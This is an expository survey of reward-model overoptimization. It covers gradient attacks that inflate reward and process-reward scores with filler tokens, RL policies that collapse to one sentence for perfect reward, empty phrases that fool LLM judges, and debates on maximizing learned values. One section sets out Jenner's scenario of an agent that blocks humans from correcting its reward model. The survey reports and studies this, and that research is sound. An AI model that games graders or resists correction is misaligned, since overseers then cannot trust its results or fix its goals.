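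Other searches have produced text that still resembles language. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used gradients to change short answers token by token. They started with a row of x's as the answer to "What is the best thing ever?" and searched for the highest score. The result was an ungrammatical jumble of warm phrases, including "authentic Love" and "Cheers friend!", that scored +9.68. A search for the lowest score from the same start produced fragments of computer code that scored −16.97.

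The warm phrases seem to continue an earlier pattern. When the researchers scored every possible single-token answer to a similar question, the answers one reward model scored highest were mostly variants of words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". The longer search seems to have added more such words and made the text less grammatical. Code fragments scored lowest here but appeared in the winning strings of Zhang and colleagues. The reward models and text lengths differed, but the conflicting results make it unlikely that reward models in general score code-like nonsense highly.

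Ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce odd but readable text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes examples from a summarizer that overoptimized its reward model. Its summaries of unrelated posts accused someone of stubbornly putting something off and ended by begging for help. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) gives an answer that repeatedly said companies should "ensure compliance and ensure trust and credibility". The learned reward was 7.1, while a stand-in for the true reward was −0.9. The repetition would fit a learned reward that rises as an approved phrase appears more often, but confirming this would require scoring the same answer with different numbers of repetitions.

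### Scores for steps of reasoning

Process reward models score each step of a solution rather than only the finished answer. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, took flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. They used gradients to find a sequence of tokens that would raise the scores of eight solutions at once, then added it to eight solutions to new problems. The table shows the results for a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose score estimates the chance of success from 0 to 1.

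| Added tokens | Score in the search | Score on new problems | Basin volume, optimized tokens | Basin volume, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.31 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.37 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.49 | 0.69 |

To find the basin volume, the researchers varied the tokens slightly, plotted the scores as a surface and measured the volume under it. A narrow spike would add almost nothing to this volume, because the score would fall as soon as the tokens changed. With 100 tokens, the volume was 1.49 around the optimized sequence and 0.69 around random tokens. Many close variants of the optimized sequence must therefore also score highly.

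An exploit can therefore depend on a specific pattern and still cover many similar strings. A search finds such a broad exploit more easily than a narrow one. A broad exploit is also harder to remove, because correcting the score of one string may leave similar strings overrated.

The volumes don't show exactly how wide the basin is, because a higher peak increases the volume even if it is no wider. The optimized score was about four times the score without added tokens, while the volume was only 2.2 times the volume around random tokens. A surface also covers only two directions of change, so the score might fall quickly in others.

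The score rose almost linearly with the number of added tokens, by 0.34 for the first 50 and 0.38 for the next 50, although the researchers optimized each length separately. Most of the added tokens were formatting or connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". This fits a trend in which signs of orderly reasoning raise the score, even though a long run of connecting words looks nothing like a normal solution.

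The attack was much weaker on larger models. On a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, the best sequence raised the score only from 0.29 to 0.35. On a Qwen model of the same size, 100 optimized tokens lowered the average score from 0.66 to 0.44, and the score on new problems also fell slightly. The optimized tokens still had a larger basin volume (1.57, compared with 0.42 for random tokens) than in the successful attack, so a large volume is not enough to show that an exploit works.

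### When a language model trains on these scores

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the failure of the attack on the Qwen model to how the model scores solutions. It gives each solution the score of its worst step, so raising one step's score doesn't help if another step still scores badly. But this rule didn't stop reinforcement learning from exploiting the model. When the researchers trained a small language model on these scores, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero. Every answer had become the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

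That sentence is ordinary text and contains no mistake, so neither a local flaw nor a continued trend explains its perfect score well. The scoring rule is at fault because it treats a lack of mistakes as success.

Training on the smaller Skywork model's scores instead produced answers that were elaborate but still wrong. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To measure how much of the gain came from style, the researchers rephrased the trained model's answers to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score, which had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641, fell to 0.472. They attribute this drop, 43% of the gain, to style.

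Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered their scores by only 0.02 on average, although the researchers measured this on the larger Skywork model. The optimized answers' scores therefore seem to depend much more on exact wording. The other 57% of the gain survived rephrasing, but it probably doesn't reflect correct reasoning either, because accuracy stayed close to zero during training. It may come from a broader tendency to score elaborate mathematics highly.

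### Readable exploits that continue a trend

Exploits based on length or style usually begin as partly useful patterns. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to strengthen one feature at a time and compared reward models' rankings with people's. In the models' training data, when only one of two answers contained a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The trained models scored the answers rewritten with lists higher 89.5% of the time. People also tended to like the lists, so the models' rankings differed from theirs in only about 15% of cases, but the figure was over 50% for jargon and for vague claims. Across the features studied, the average correlation with preference was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

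This is good evidence that reward models can amplify weak patterns in their data. Optimization can then push the same feature to more extreme values than any training example has, as in the extrapolation account.

The direction of a trend depends on the data, so an endlessly long answer is not always the extrapolation optimum. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that an older reward model favored long answers to school mathematics problems, but several newer ones penalized them. The developers had selected the newer models' training data to avoid a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. One of the newer models, the Llama reward model that Zhang and colleagues attacked, still tended to score longer answers higher on a broader benchmark (rank correlation 0.27), perhaps because longer answers were often better.

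Fein and colleagues could reduce the length bias by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal values, which is consistent with the bias being a simple trend. The same method didn't work well for agreement with users. The Llama reward model favored a user's wrong answer 31% of the time and the Qwen one 24%, even on questions they otherwise got right. Removing the direction linked to agreement also reduced agreement with users who were correct. Flattery therefore seems to score well because of a learned association that is hard to separate from useful judgments. This association can cause errors close to the training data, since a single suggestion from the user is enough.

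Minor politeness markers can have a similar effect. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that adding them to the worse answers reduced a Skywork reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Although the edits are small, the cause is probably a learned preference for politeness rather than an arbitrary flaw. Emojis may work similarly. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list them among the superficial cues that language models exploit to raise their rewards. If the score rises with every extra emoji, the reward model is continuing a trend, but if only the first emoji raises it, a local flaw is more likely.

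Correcting one bias in a reward can cause a language model to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the same Llama reward model's scores, with a KL penalty. When they added a penalty for length, the answers became shorter but also overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. So training on this reward model's scores doesn't always produce gibberish.

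### Short phrases that fool model judges

A language model can also act as a judge that decides whether an answer matches a reference solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that such judges often accepted empty phrases such as "Thought process:", and sometimes just a colon. They noticed the problem when a language model in training began to give only short openings like these and still earned rewards. Averaged across ten such responses and five sets of questions, the acceptance rate was 67% for one large open model and 15% for GPT-4o.

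High scores for strings such as a colon are better explained by local flaws than by a continued trend, because a colon doesn't contain more of anything that makes an answer good. These phrases are common in ordinary solutions but unusual as complete answers. The flaws aren't confined to exact strings, since GPT-4o also accepted "mental process" as a correct answer to 16% of the problems in one school mathematics set.

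Judges seem to accept empty phrases partly because their training data lacks similar text labeled as wrong. Zhao and colleagues took the opening sentences of 20,000 solutions, labeled them as wrong answers and added them to a judge's training data. The judge trained on this data accepted almost none of the empty phrases in the test, even though the added examples didn't include them.

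## How the search method decides which error is found

An error in a learned reward does harm only if the search can reach it. Best-of-n can find an error only if the original model sometimes produces outputs that trigger it. Reinforcement learning can reach outputs that the original model would almost never produce, as long as a series of smaller improvements in reward leads to them. Gradient ascent on an input doesn't depend on how probable the input is, but it needs a gradient to follow. Planning with a world model, a network that predicts the result of an action, can use either sampling or gradients.

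### The reach of best-of-n

Suppose a language model produces a certain output with probability p. The chance that at least one of n independent samples is this output is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. Best-of-n can return only an output it has sampled, so it returns this one with probability at most np, however high its score. If p is 10^−30 and n is 10,000, that probability is at most 10^−26.

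The KL divergence has a limit too. For any output, let u be the probability that a random output scores no higher. For a single random output, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples falls below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so its density at u is nu^(n−1). The original density is 1 everywhere, so the KL divergence is the average logarithm of the new density:

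KL = ∫₀¹ nu^(n−1) × ln(nu^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 10,000, this is about 8.2 nats. Making an output of probability 10^−30 nearly certain costs ln(10^30), or about 69 nats.

The derivation assumes that no single output has a noticeable probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though researchers had often used it as if it were always exact. If a model outputs heads or tails with equal probability and the reward favors heads, the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the likeliest output is far below 1.

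The table shows how slowly the limit rises and how likely the samples are to include a flaw that appears in one in 100,000 answers.

| Samples | Greatest KL divergence (nats) | Chance of drawing the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 9.5% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | more than 99.9% |

An ordinary answer can also have a probability of 10^−30. If each token has a probability of one half given the tokens before it, any particular answer of 100 tokens is about that improbable. Whether best-of-n finds a flaw therefore depends on the total probability of all the answers that share it. A high KL divergence also doesn't prove that the outputs are strange, because a policy that always gives the same ordinary answer of 100 tokens has moved about 69 nats as well.

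### How reinforcement learning gets further

Reinforcement learning samples from the current policy instead of the original one, so once it has made high-scoring outputs more common, it can reach better ones that were previously too rare to find. Suppose 30 stages lead from ordinary answers to an output of probability 10^−30, and each stage scores higher than the last. If one answer in ten reaches the next stage, 50 samples will include such an answer 99.5% of the time. About 1,500 samples would then usually be enough for all 30 stages, while sampling from the original model would take around 10^30. The total divergence from the original model is still 69 nats, but each stage adds only ln 10, or 2.3.

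This works only if the intermediate stages earn more reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to produce one exact movie quotation. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 training steps, then learned it. Another model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. When similar strings earned partial credit, reinforcement learning could teach outputs whose initial probability was negligible.

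Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved a similar result for a simplified language model with fixed internal features and one correct answer per prompt. If the reward is based only on finished answers, the number of evaluations needed is proportional to 1/α, where α is the original model's probability of producing the correct answer. When that probability is no better than random guessing, the number can grow exponentially with the answer's length. If the reward also checks the answer after each token, the number grows only in proportion to the length and, at worst, the vocabulary size. For an answer of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, ignoring other factors, the first kind of reward would require 10^30 evaluations and the second 10,000.

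The rewards in this work were correct, but a policy can climb toward an error in the same way. Reinforcement learning should easily exploit a learned reward's bias toward length, since each slightly longer answer scores slightly higher. It would probably miss a single overrated string surrounded by low-scoring ones.

A policy can also gain reward from an error it produces only occasionally. Producing an output 1% of the time when its probability under the reference policy is 10^−30 adds only about 0.63 nats to the KL divergence, so a KL penalty may not prevent this if a few errors have extremely high scores.

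### The 2022 overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues found simple curves that describe how the true reward rose and fell in their experiments. A large reward model, which they call the "gold" model, supplied this true reward. The policy was a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, and it also wrote the answers that were compared to train the smaller reward models.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold model's score R:

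- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The fitted numbers α and β differ between the two methods. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β an earlier decline. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β, so halving β doubles the peak score. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), but it can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

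β decreased smoothly as reward models got larger. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score, but training four times on the same data didn't help. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

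Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence of reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while for best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of n. This helps explain why reinforcement learning used so much more KL divergence. The two methods' results were more alike when compared at the same learned reward. Reinforcement learning initially had the lower gold score but later reached a higher peak.

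The best-of-n results show that overoptimization can happen even with answers the original model would write. The candidates came from the same kind of source as the reward model's training answers, and the search only picked unusual ones. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the search's pick from ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The pick from 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a higher learned reward but a gold score of −0.34. The pick from 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, so individual questions don't follow the smooth average curve.

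The curves don't show what caused the decline, because either many small flaws or a single wrongly extrapolated trend could make the true reward rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues expected out-of-distribution errors to be mostly responsible but didn't test this. A policy's KL divergence can also increase through changes that affect neither reward.

### Where optimized answers end up

More recent measurements suggest that reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model than some other kinds of training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that among policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends toward those with the lowest KL divergence from the original model, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, can end arbitrarily far away. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that a linear approximation around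 the original model closely matches models trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, but not models trained by supervised fine-tuning. Even if a model stays close to the original while learning a task well, it may not do so while exploiting a flawed reward.

Small changes per token also add up over a long answer. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that most of the fine-tuning runs it measured stayed within 0.3 nats per token. At that limit, a 28-token answer exceeds the 8.2 nats of best-of-10,000, and a 300-token answer reaches 90 nats.

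In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences, then compared its internal values for answers written before and after reinforcement learning. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the original answers vary little. Across four language models, answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward were far from the original ones. The share of such outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply.

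This fits the view that overoptimized answers move away from familiar ones, but the result depends on the measure of distance. With straight-line distance, the exploitative answers overlapped heavily with the others. Outliers in a standard reward model's internal values didn't reliably indicate exploitation. The comparison also used the original policy's answers rather than the reward model's training data, and an outlier's high score could come from either a trend or a specific pattern.

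### Gradient search on inputs

Gradient ascent computes the right direction for every input value at once, so a single step can find a change that random search would almost certainly miss. In the earlier example of a color image with 150,528 brightness values, changing every value by 0.05 in the right direction raised the score by 19.4. Choosing the directions at random would get them all right with a probability of about 10^−45,313, and the best of 10,000 random choices would raise the score by only about 0.19.

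The learned reward's slope can also mislead the search. Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen tested this in a small experiment, which they posted on the forum LessWrong in answer to the question *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart*. Their true reward was a network with ten inputs between 0 and 1 and three hidden layers of ten tanh units, trained on random data to make it irregular. They trained a second network of the same design to imitate it from 50 random points.

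One experiment measured the learned and true rewards of a million random inputs, then changed each input with 50 gradient steps to raise its learned reward and measured both rewards again. It compared inputs with nearly the same learned reward and averaged the results over ten repetitions. At the same learned reward, the inputs found by gradient search had a fairly consistently lower true reward than the random ones. As a check, the experiment also took the best of 100 random inputs, whose true reward was no lower than that of a single random input with the same learned reward.

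Training the second network to match the true reward's slopes instead of its values reversed the result, and gradient search then did better than random sampling. This suggests the problem was incorrect slopes, which a network can have even if its values at the training points are accurate. The experiment doesn't show whether the errors were near the data or far from it. Fifty points are very few in ten dimensions, so most inputs were probably some distance from all of them.

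Others who replied to the question disagreed about which method is safer in general. One pointed out that a narrow error with a broad base would attract gradient search, while random sampling would rarely hit it. Another argued that working rocket designs probably have many nearly working neighbors, while a design that manipulates its evaluator may be fragile. Gradient search could then favor the working designs. The answer depends on whether good solutions or errors have a wider region around them that leads gradient search to them. Errors can have a wide one, as in the successful attack by Tiwari and colleagues.

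### Planning with a world model

A planner uses a world model to predict where sequences of actions will lead, and looks for the one that ends closest to a goal. A short predicted distance from the goal plays the role of a high learned reward. A common planner, the cross-entropy method (CEM), repeats a kind of best-of-n. One standard version samples 300 action sequences, keeps the best 30 and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. If each round narrowed the search to exactly the best tenth of the previous round's distribution, 30 rounds would reach the best 10^−30 of the original distribution with only 9,000 samples.

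Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran the plan in a simulator after every round. On the Wall task, where an agent must pass through a door, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. It then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems an earlier plan had solved.

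Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, found CEM much more reliable than gradient search. On a maze task, the gap between predicted and actual cost grew during gradient search, but CEM had almost no gap. This is compatible with the results of Tian and colleagues, because they found no lost solutions when CEM used the same type of world model on this maze.

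To improve the world model for gradient search, Agrawal and colleagues then tried either adding the actual results of the planner's own action sequences to the training data or training on perturbed inputs chosen to increase the prediction error. The table gives success rates when the planner could replan along the way.

| Task | Gradient search | With the planner's own data | With perturbed inputs | CEM, original model |
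|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Pushing a block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |

The planner's own data helped only in the maze, and even there it didn't reduce the gap between predicted and actual cost. This suggests that missing data wasn't the main problem, since the added data should then have helped on every task. Training on perturbed inputs reduced the gap and smoothed the cost as a function of the actions, which suggests local flaws. But the perturbations could be as large as the usual variation in the data, so this training also covered some unfamiliar inputs. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) also treats sensitivity to small changes as a problem for gradient search. Its planner ignores the gradient through the predicted states but keeps the gradient through the actions.

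How far a failed plan is from the training data depends on whether one measures its predicted end state or its actions. Tian and colleagues found that nearly all the failed plans had predicted end states as close to the training data as real end states were. On Wall, some of the actions were outside the range of the data, and limiting them to that range cut the share of lost solutions from 52% to 37%. On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, only 3% of the actions were outside the range, and the same limit left the share at 16%. There, the world model mispredicted the result of combining familiar actions.

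The main cause on Wall was incorrect training data. The recorded positions showed the agent moving only half as far as it did in the images, so the world model underestimated the effect of each action and the planner chose actions that were too large. After the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, the share of lost solutions fell to 5%.

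## The argument over maximizing learned human values

In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that human value is fragile because leaving out one component can ruin the result. An AI system that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with endless repeats of one perfect moment. Researchers disagree about whether this applies to values that a network learns from examples. Much of what they dispute is where a search for the highest learned score would end up, and whether a capable AI system would run such a search.

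### Faces and noses

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that removing a whole component is a large change, so it is weak evidence about the small errors a network makes after training on many examples. A face without a nose doesn't look human, so faces are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense too, yet image generators don't leave out noses. Almost none of the faces on a website of computer-generated portraits had an obvious defect, although Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. A child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, and a person who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, but networks make different mistakes.

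Grace also argues that learned values don't have to be perfect. People's values differ, and one person could reach different conclusions depending on how they happened to reflect. Human values therefore cover a range, and an AI system whose values fell within it might shape the future no worse than some other person would. More training data should narrow the gap between learned and intended values, though the gap could still be very large if a system only pretended to have the intended values during training. Apart from that case, she finds it hard to describe a slight difference that would be catastrophic, and valuing satisfaction a little too much relative to joy doesn't seem to be one.

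How much a small gap guarantees depends on how one measures it. Suppose the learned score is never wrong by more than ε on any option the system could choose. Then the highest-scoring option is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the score can overrate that option by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. A gap that is small in this sense would support Grace's conclusion.

But training makes errors small only on average. On the artificial spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, a search found mistakes that testing random points had missed. The generated faces are also random samples, so although they are good evidence about typical errors, they are weak evidence about the worst ones.

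### The most face-like image

Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, replied on Twitter that he was waiting for the image a network rates as most face-like to look human. He accepted that AI systems can learn what a face is, but argued that the "faciest possible thing" they could produce would not look much like one. His other objections included the difficulty of making a system pursue a human concept that it has learned.

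Experiments on ordinary image classifiers support Soares, since the images these classifiers score highest look like noise or strange patterns. However, classifiers trained to resist small changes to an image do better in limited searches. The experiments used digits, animals and objects, and nobody in the discussion that followed reported trying faces.

Some participants in that discussion thought Soares had asked for the wrong image. A face generator turns a list of random numbers, each normally distributed around zero, into a picture. The most probable list is all zeros, and one participant gave this list to the generator StyleGAN2 and got an ordinary human face. People use generators by sampling from them, and nobody needs to find the picture that maximizes a classifier's face score.

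This is a fair description of how generators work, but sampling from a model is very different from maximizing its probabilities. Participants noted that the most probable long text under a language model tends to be one word repeated over and over. For example, suppose each token of a natural essay has a probability of one half. A particular 600-token essay then has a probability of about 10^−181. If the model starts repeating itself only once in a trillion texts, but continues with a probability of 99% per token, a repetitive text of the same length has a probability of about 2 × 10^−15. Sampling would almost never produce the repetitive text, but a search for the most probable text would choose it over any natural essay.

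The portrait generator also depended on a learned score during training. It was trained to make pictures that a second network, the discriminator, would classify as photographs, while the discriminator was trained to tell the two apart. One participant predicted that the faces would become strange if the discriminator stopped learning while the generator continued. The realistic portraits therefore don't show that a fixed score is safe to maximize.

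The main reply to the defense of sampling was that an agent uses a score to choose. Someone who wants an excellent essay doesn't want the most typical one, and a function that scores future states of the world is useful only for selecting among them. The function therefore has to stay accurate when an agent searches for the highest-scoring states, and success at producing typical faces is only weak evidence that a learned score would.

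One defender of Grace's analogy suggested that an agent could also plan by sampling, using a model of plausible plans and a score that steers it toward good ones. If P(x) is the probability of plan x under the model and U(x) is its score, one such method chooses plans with a probability proportional to

P(x) × e^(U(x)/λ)

where a smaller λ makes the score count for more. If scores lie between 0 and 10 and λ is 1, the score can make a plan at most about 22,000 times as likely. A flawed plan with an original probability of 10^−30 would remain extremely unlikely. If the score can grow without limit, however, the same plan can come to dominate the choice.

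A critic objected that this method sacrifices quality for typicality. That matters little for faces, which are common in the training pictures. The critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would rarely produce good faces, however well a classifier guided it. Plans for doing something unprecedented might have the same problem. The defender expected an agent to extend its range by retraining on the results of its own plans, and pointed out that people can plan for unusual futures.

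Soares's reply therefore shows that a model's realistic samples don't guarantee that its maximum is safe. It doesn't show that every capable system must seek a maximum, and neither side tested planning by sampling.

### Whether adversarial examples are the right analogy

*On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, a 2017 comment by Mind on the essay *Goodhart's Curse*, had already connected this problem to adversarial examples. If a neural network estimates a state's value from high-level features, an AI system can manipulate the state until the network outputs a high value, which Mind called the standard problem of adversarial examples.

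A commenter on an earlier essay by Grace about fragile values questioned that comparison. In Manheim and Garrabrant's vocabulary, adversarial examples correspond to adversarial failure, but an AI system that optimizes the universe for an imperfect idea of the good is a case of extremal failure. Adversarial examples prove that a network's concepts can differ dramatically from people's. The commenter suggested that only an adversary might ever find the differences, in which case they would matter much less.

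The commenter proposed checking whether the image that a classifier scores as most like a cat looks like a cat to people. If it does, the world with the highest learned score might also be fairly good. In the same comment, they quoted *Feature Visualization* on the noise that unrestricted searches produce, and conceded that this might settle the question.

The commenter was right that a search without limits is likely to move away from the training data. But the absence of an adversary doesn't remove the problem, because ordinary gradient search can find rare errors without one. The noise images are adversarial optima that also lie far from the data, so a failure can be extremal and still depend on a specific pattern.

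*Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives another reason to care about adversarial examples when there is no adversary. Suppose people believe they have trained a network to recognize birds, but it misses many obvious birds and accepts many things that clearly aren't birds. Adversarial examples reveal this mismatch, which anyone who plans to rely on the network's concept of a bird needs to know about. On this view, these examples are useful evidence about what the network learned, even if the optimum of a real search lies somewhere else.

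Another difficulty, raised by the alignment researcher John Wentworth in the same exchange, is that nobody knows the right measure of distance. Two outcomes that are similar by a network's measure may be very different to a person. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that networks seem good at learning such measures. He argued that simple mathematical rules for vision or speech would be fragile too, yet machine learning handles both. He attributed adversarial examples to training data that is not rich enough, and expected networks to learn concepts much closer to people's if they had more varied images, sound, touch and the chance to interact with objects.

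Wentworth agreed that this could happen for trees but doubted that it would for values. People largely agree about what a tree is, and the concept helps predict what will happen, while values also concern situations that never occur. He also wanted some way to verify that the concepts match. He argued that an engineer designing the world's largest bridge would simulate it rather than simply extrapolate from smaller bridges. Shah answered that he was predicting what would probably happen, not offering a guarantee.

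They disagreed less about a fixed score. Shah thought freezing a system's learned values and then greatly increasing its abilities would be reasonably likely to go badly, but he expected a real system to keep learning. His optimism therefore depends on corrections arriving in time, as they did for the portrait generator.

### Plans carried out for the first time

Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, described a case in which human judgments would arrive too late. He made the favorable assumptions that people can judge outcomes perfectly, though at great expense, and that they train a reward model on these judgments while the agent learns. He also assumed that the agent tries to maximize the reward model's score and has no hidden goals.

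If the agent had to learn by trial and error, people would see the first times it earned high reward in strange ways and correct the reward model with new labels. But an agent that can plan could predict that a sequence of actions leads to a state with an enormous learned reward, carry it out without having tried it before, and cause a catastrophe before anyone can label the result. The agent might also predict that people will correct the reward model, and try to stop them because the correction scores badly under the current model.

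Jenner gave the example of an agent that reads the reward model's weights, uses gradients to find a state with an extremely high score, and then looks for a way to bring that state about. He didn't expect an agent to follow this exact plan. He argued more broadly that there are so many unfamiliar states that a function that fits the training data will probably score some of them above every familiar one.

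As a rough calculation, suppose there are 10 million kinds of unfamiliar state, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring higher than every familiar state. The chance that at least one does is 99.995%. Most unfamiliar inputs may well get average scores, as Kang and colleagues found, but a single exception is enough to lead the search away from familiar states.

Jenner concluded that safety here requires more than resistance to adversarial examples. A reward model that is robust to every small change near its training data could still be wrong about states far away, and a planner could choose one of those states. Santurkar and colleagues' searches of classifiers suggest that local robustness also helps farther from the training data, but nobody has shown that it makes the global maximum safe.

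The argument holds only if the agent can reach the state. Its world model must predict the route well enough, and errors could ruin the plan long before the agent reaches an unfamiliar state. In the planning experiments of Tian and colleagues, nearly all the failed plans had familiar predicted end states, so the experiments give little direct support for Jenner's scenario. The planners were also given goals similar to their data, whereas a search for an unlimited score has no such goal. Jenner thought future reward models might generalize well enough, but his best guess was that the problem is serious.

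### Agents that do not look for the highest score

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that designers create much of this problem by choosing the wrong kind of goal. In the design he criticized, one part of a system proposes plans and another part, the grader, scores them. The first part's only goal is the highest score, so a plan that gets it by exploiting the grader's errors meets that goal, even if the grader was meant to measure something sensible, such as the number of diamonds a plan would produce.

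He illustrated this with two children, one who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and another who wants to work hard. The first child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives higher ratings to plans that keep him near the teacher. Later he discovers that a strange set of symbols on a blackboard, viewed with his head tilted at a particular angle, makes his model of his mother return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The symbols are a distant adversarial optimum that the second child has no reason to look for.

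The second child still plans. He imagines a few possibilities, judges them and picks one, and he may notice that chatting about video games will distract him in class. Turner thought people work similarly, and reported that he usually considers at most three plans. A sensible agent would also foresee that searching every possible plan for the highest score would turn up a plan that fools it, so it would avoid such a search. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a planner of equal intelligence.

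A critic imagined the second child reading about neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that this could happen. The child would have overrated a terrible plan, but he wouldn't have been searching for plans he would overrate.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that even a limited search can go wrong, since people invent and join destructive cults and ideologies even though each of them considers few plans. Turner attributed most such cases to other people who design ideas to win support. Dai replied that many bad ideologies come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions, and that an AI system as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does.

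Suppose one plan in a million would completely fool an agent. An agent that considers three ordinary plans per decision would encounter about three such plans in a million decisions, while one that searches a billion plans per decision would encounter about a thousand in every decision. Turner's design therefore makes each decision much less dangerous, but an agent that makes enough decisions will still encounter a plan that fools it, unless it can also recognize and avoid the parts of the search likely to contain such plans.

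Dai also worried that if searching for the highest score makes an AI system more effective, developers who avoid it may lose to those who don't. Turner thought it would make a system less effective, because a system that searches everything must spend effort defending its judgment against its own search. Another critic replied that unless planning turns out to be useless, or everyone can be persuaded not to build systems that search for high-scoring plans, researchers will have to make such systems safe anyway.

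There was also disagreement about whether people are a counterexample. One critic thought the human brain chooses plans roughly by optimizing an internal grader's output. Another compared this process to guided image generation, where a model of what is plausible limits the effect of the score. When Dai asked how to give a child the second kind of motivation, Turner said he didn't know how to do it perfectly, but that some people do care about working hard, so such minds are possible. This shows that planning doesn't logically require a global maximum, but not that training would produce such an agent or that the agent would remain competitive.

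### How much a nearby optimum can cost

If a search does maximize a learned score, the location of the optimum affects how bad the result can be. Let V be the true value of a state, and suppose that V changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the search ends at x*, within a distance δ of a familiar state x₀, then

V(x*) ≥ V(x₀) − L × δ

With an L of 2 and a δ of 0.5, the search can end at most 1 point below the familiar state. The learned score doesn't appear in the formula, so this limit holds however wrong the score is. At a distance of 1,000, the limit still holds but allows a loss of 2,000 points, so it offers no protection. The earlier one-dimensional example has the same pattern, with a small loss at the spike near the data and a huge one far along the slope.

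The argument works well for photographs. Changing every pixel slightly leaves a picture that people value about as much as the original, so an image generator that exploits only tiny pixel changes does little damage. Many other things can lose most of their value through a very small change:

| Original | Small change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A prescription for 5 mg | One extra zero | Ten times the intended dose |
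| "Do not open the valve" | One word missing | The opposite instruction |
| A terabyte of encrypted records | The only copy of a 32-byte key erased | Every record unreadable |
| A healthy person | A clot a few millimeters wide in an artery to the brain | Disability or death |

The formula still holds in these cases, but only with an enormous L. If editing one character can cause a loss of 100 points, L is at least 100 per character, and a limit of five edits allows a loss of 500. That limit rules nothing out when the best and worst outcomes are only 100 points apart.

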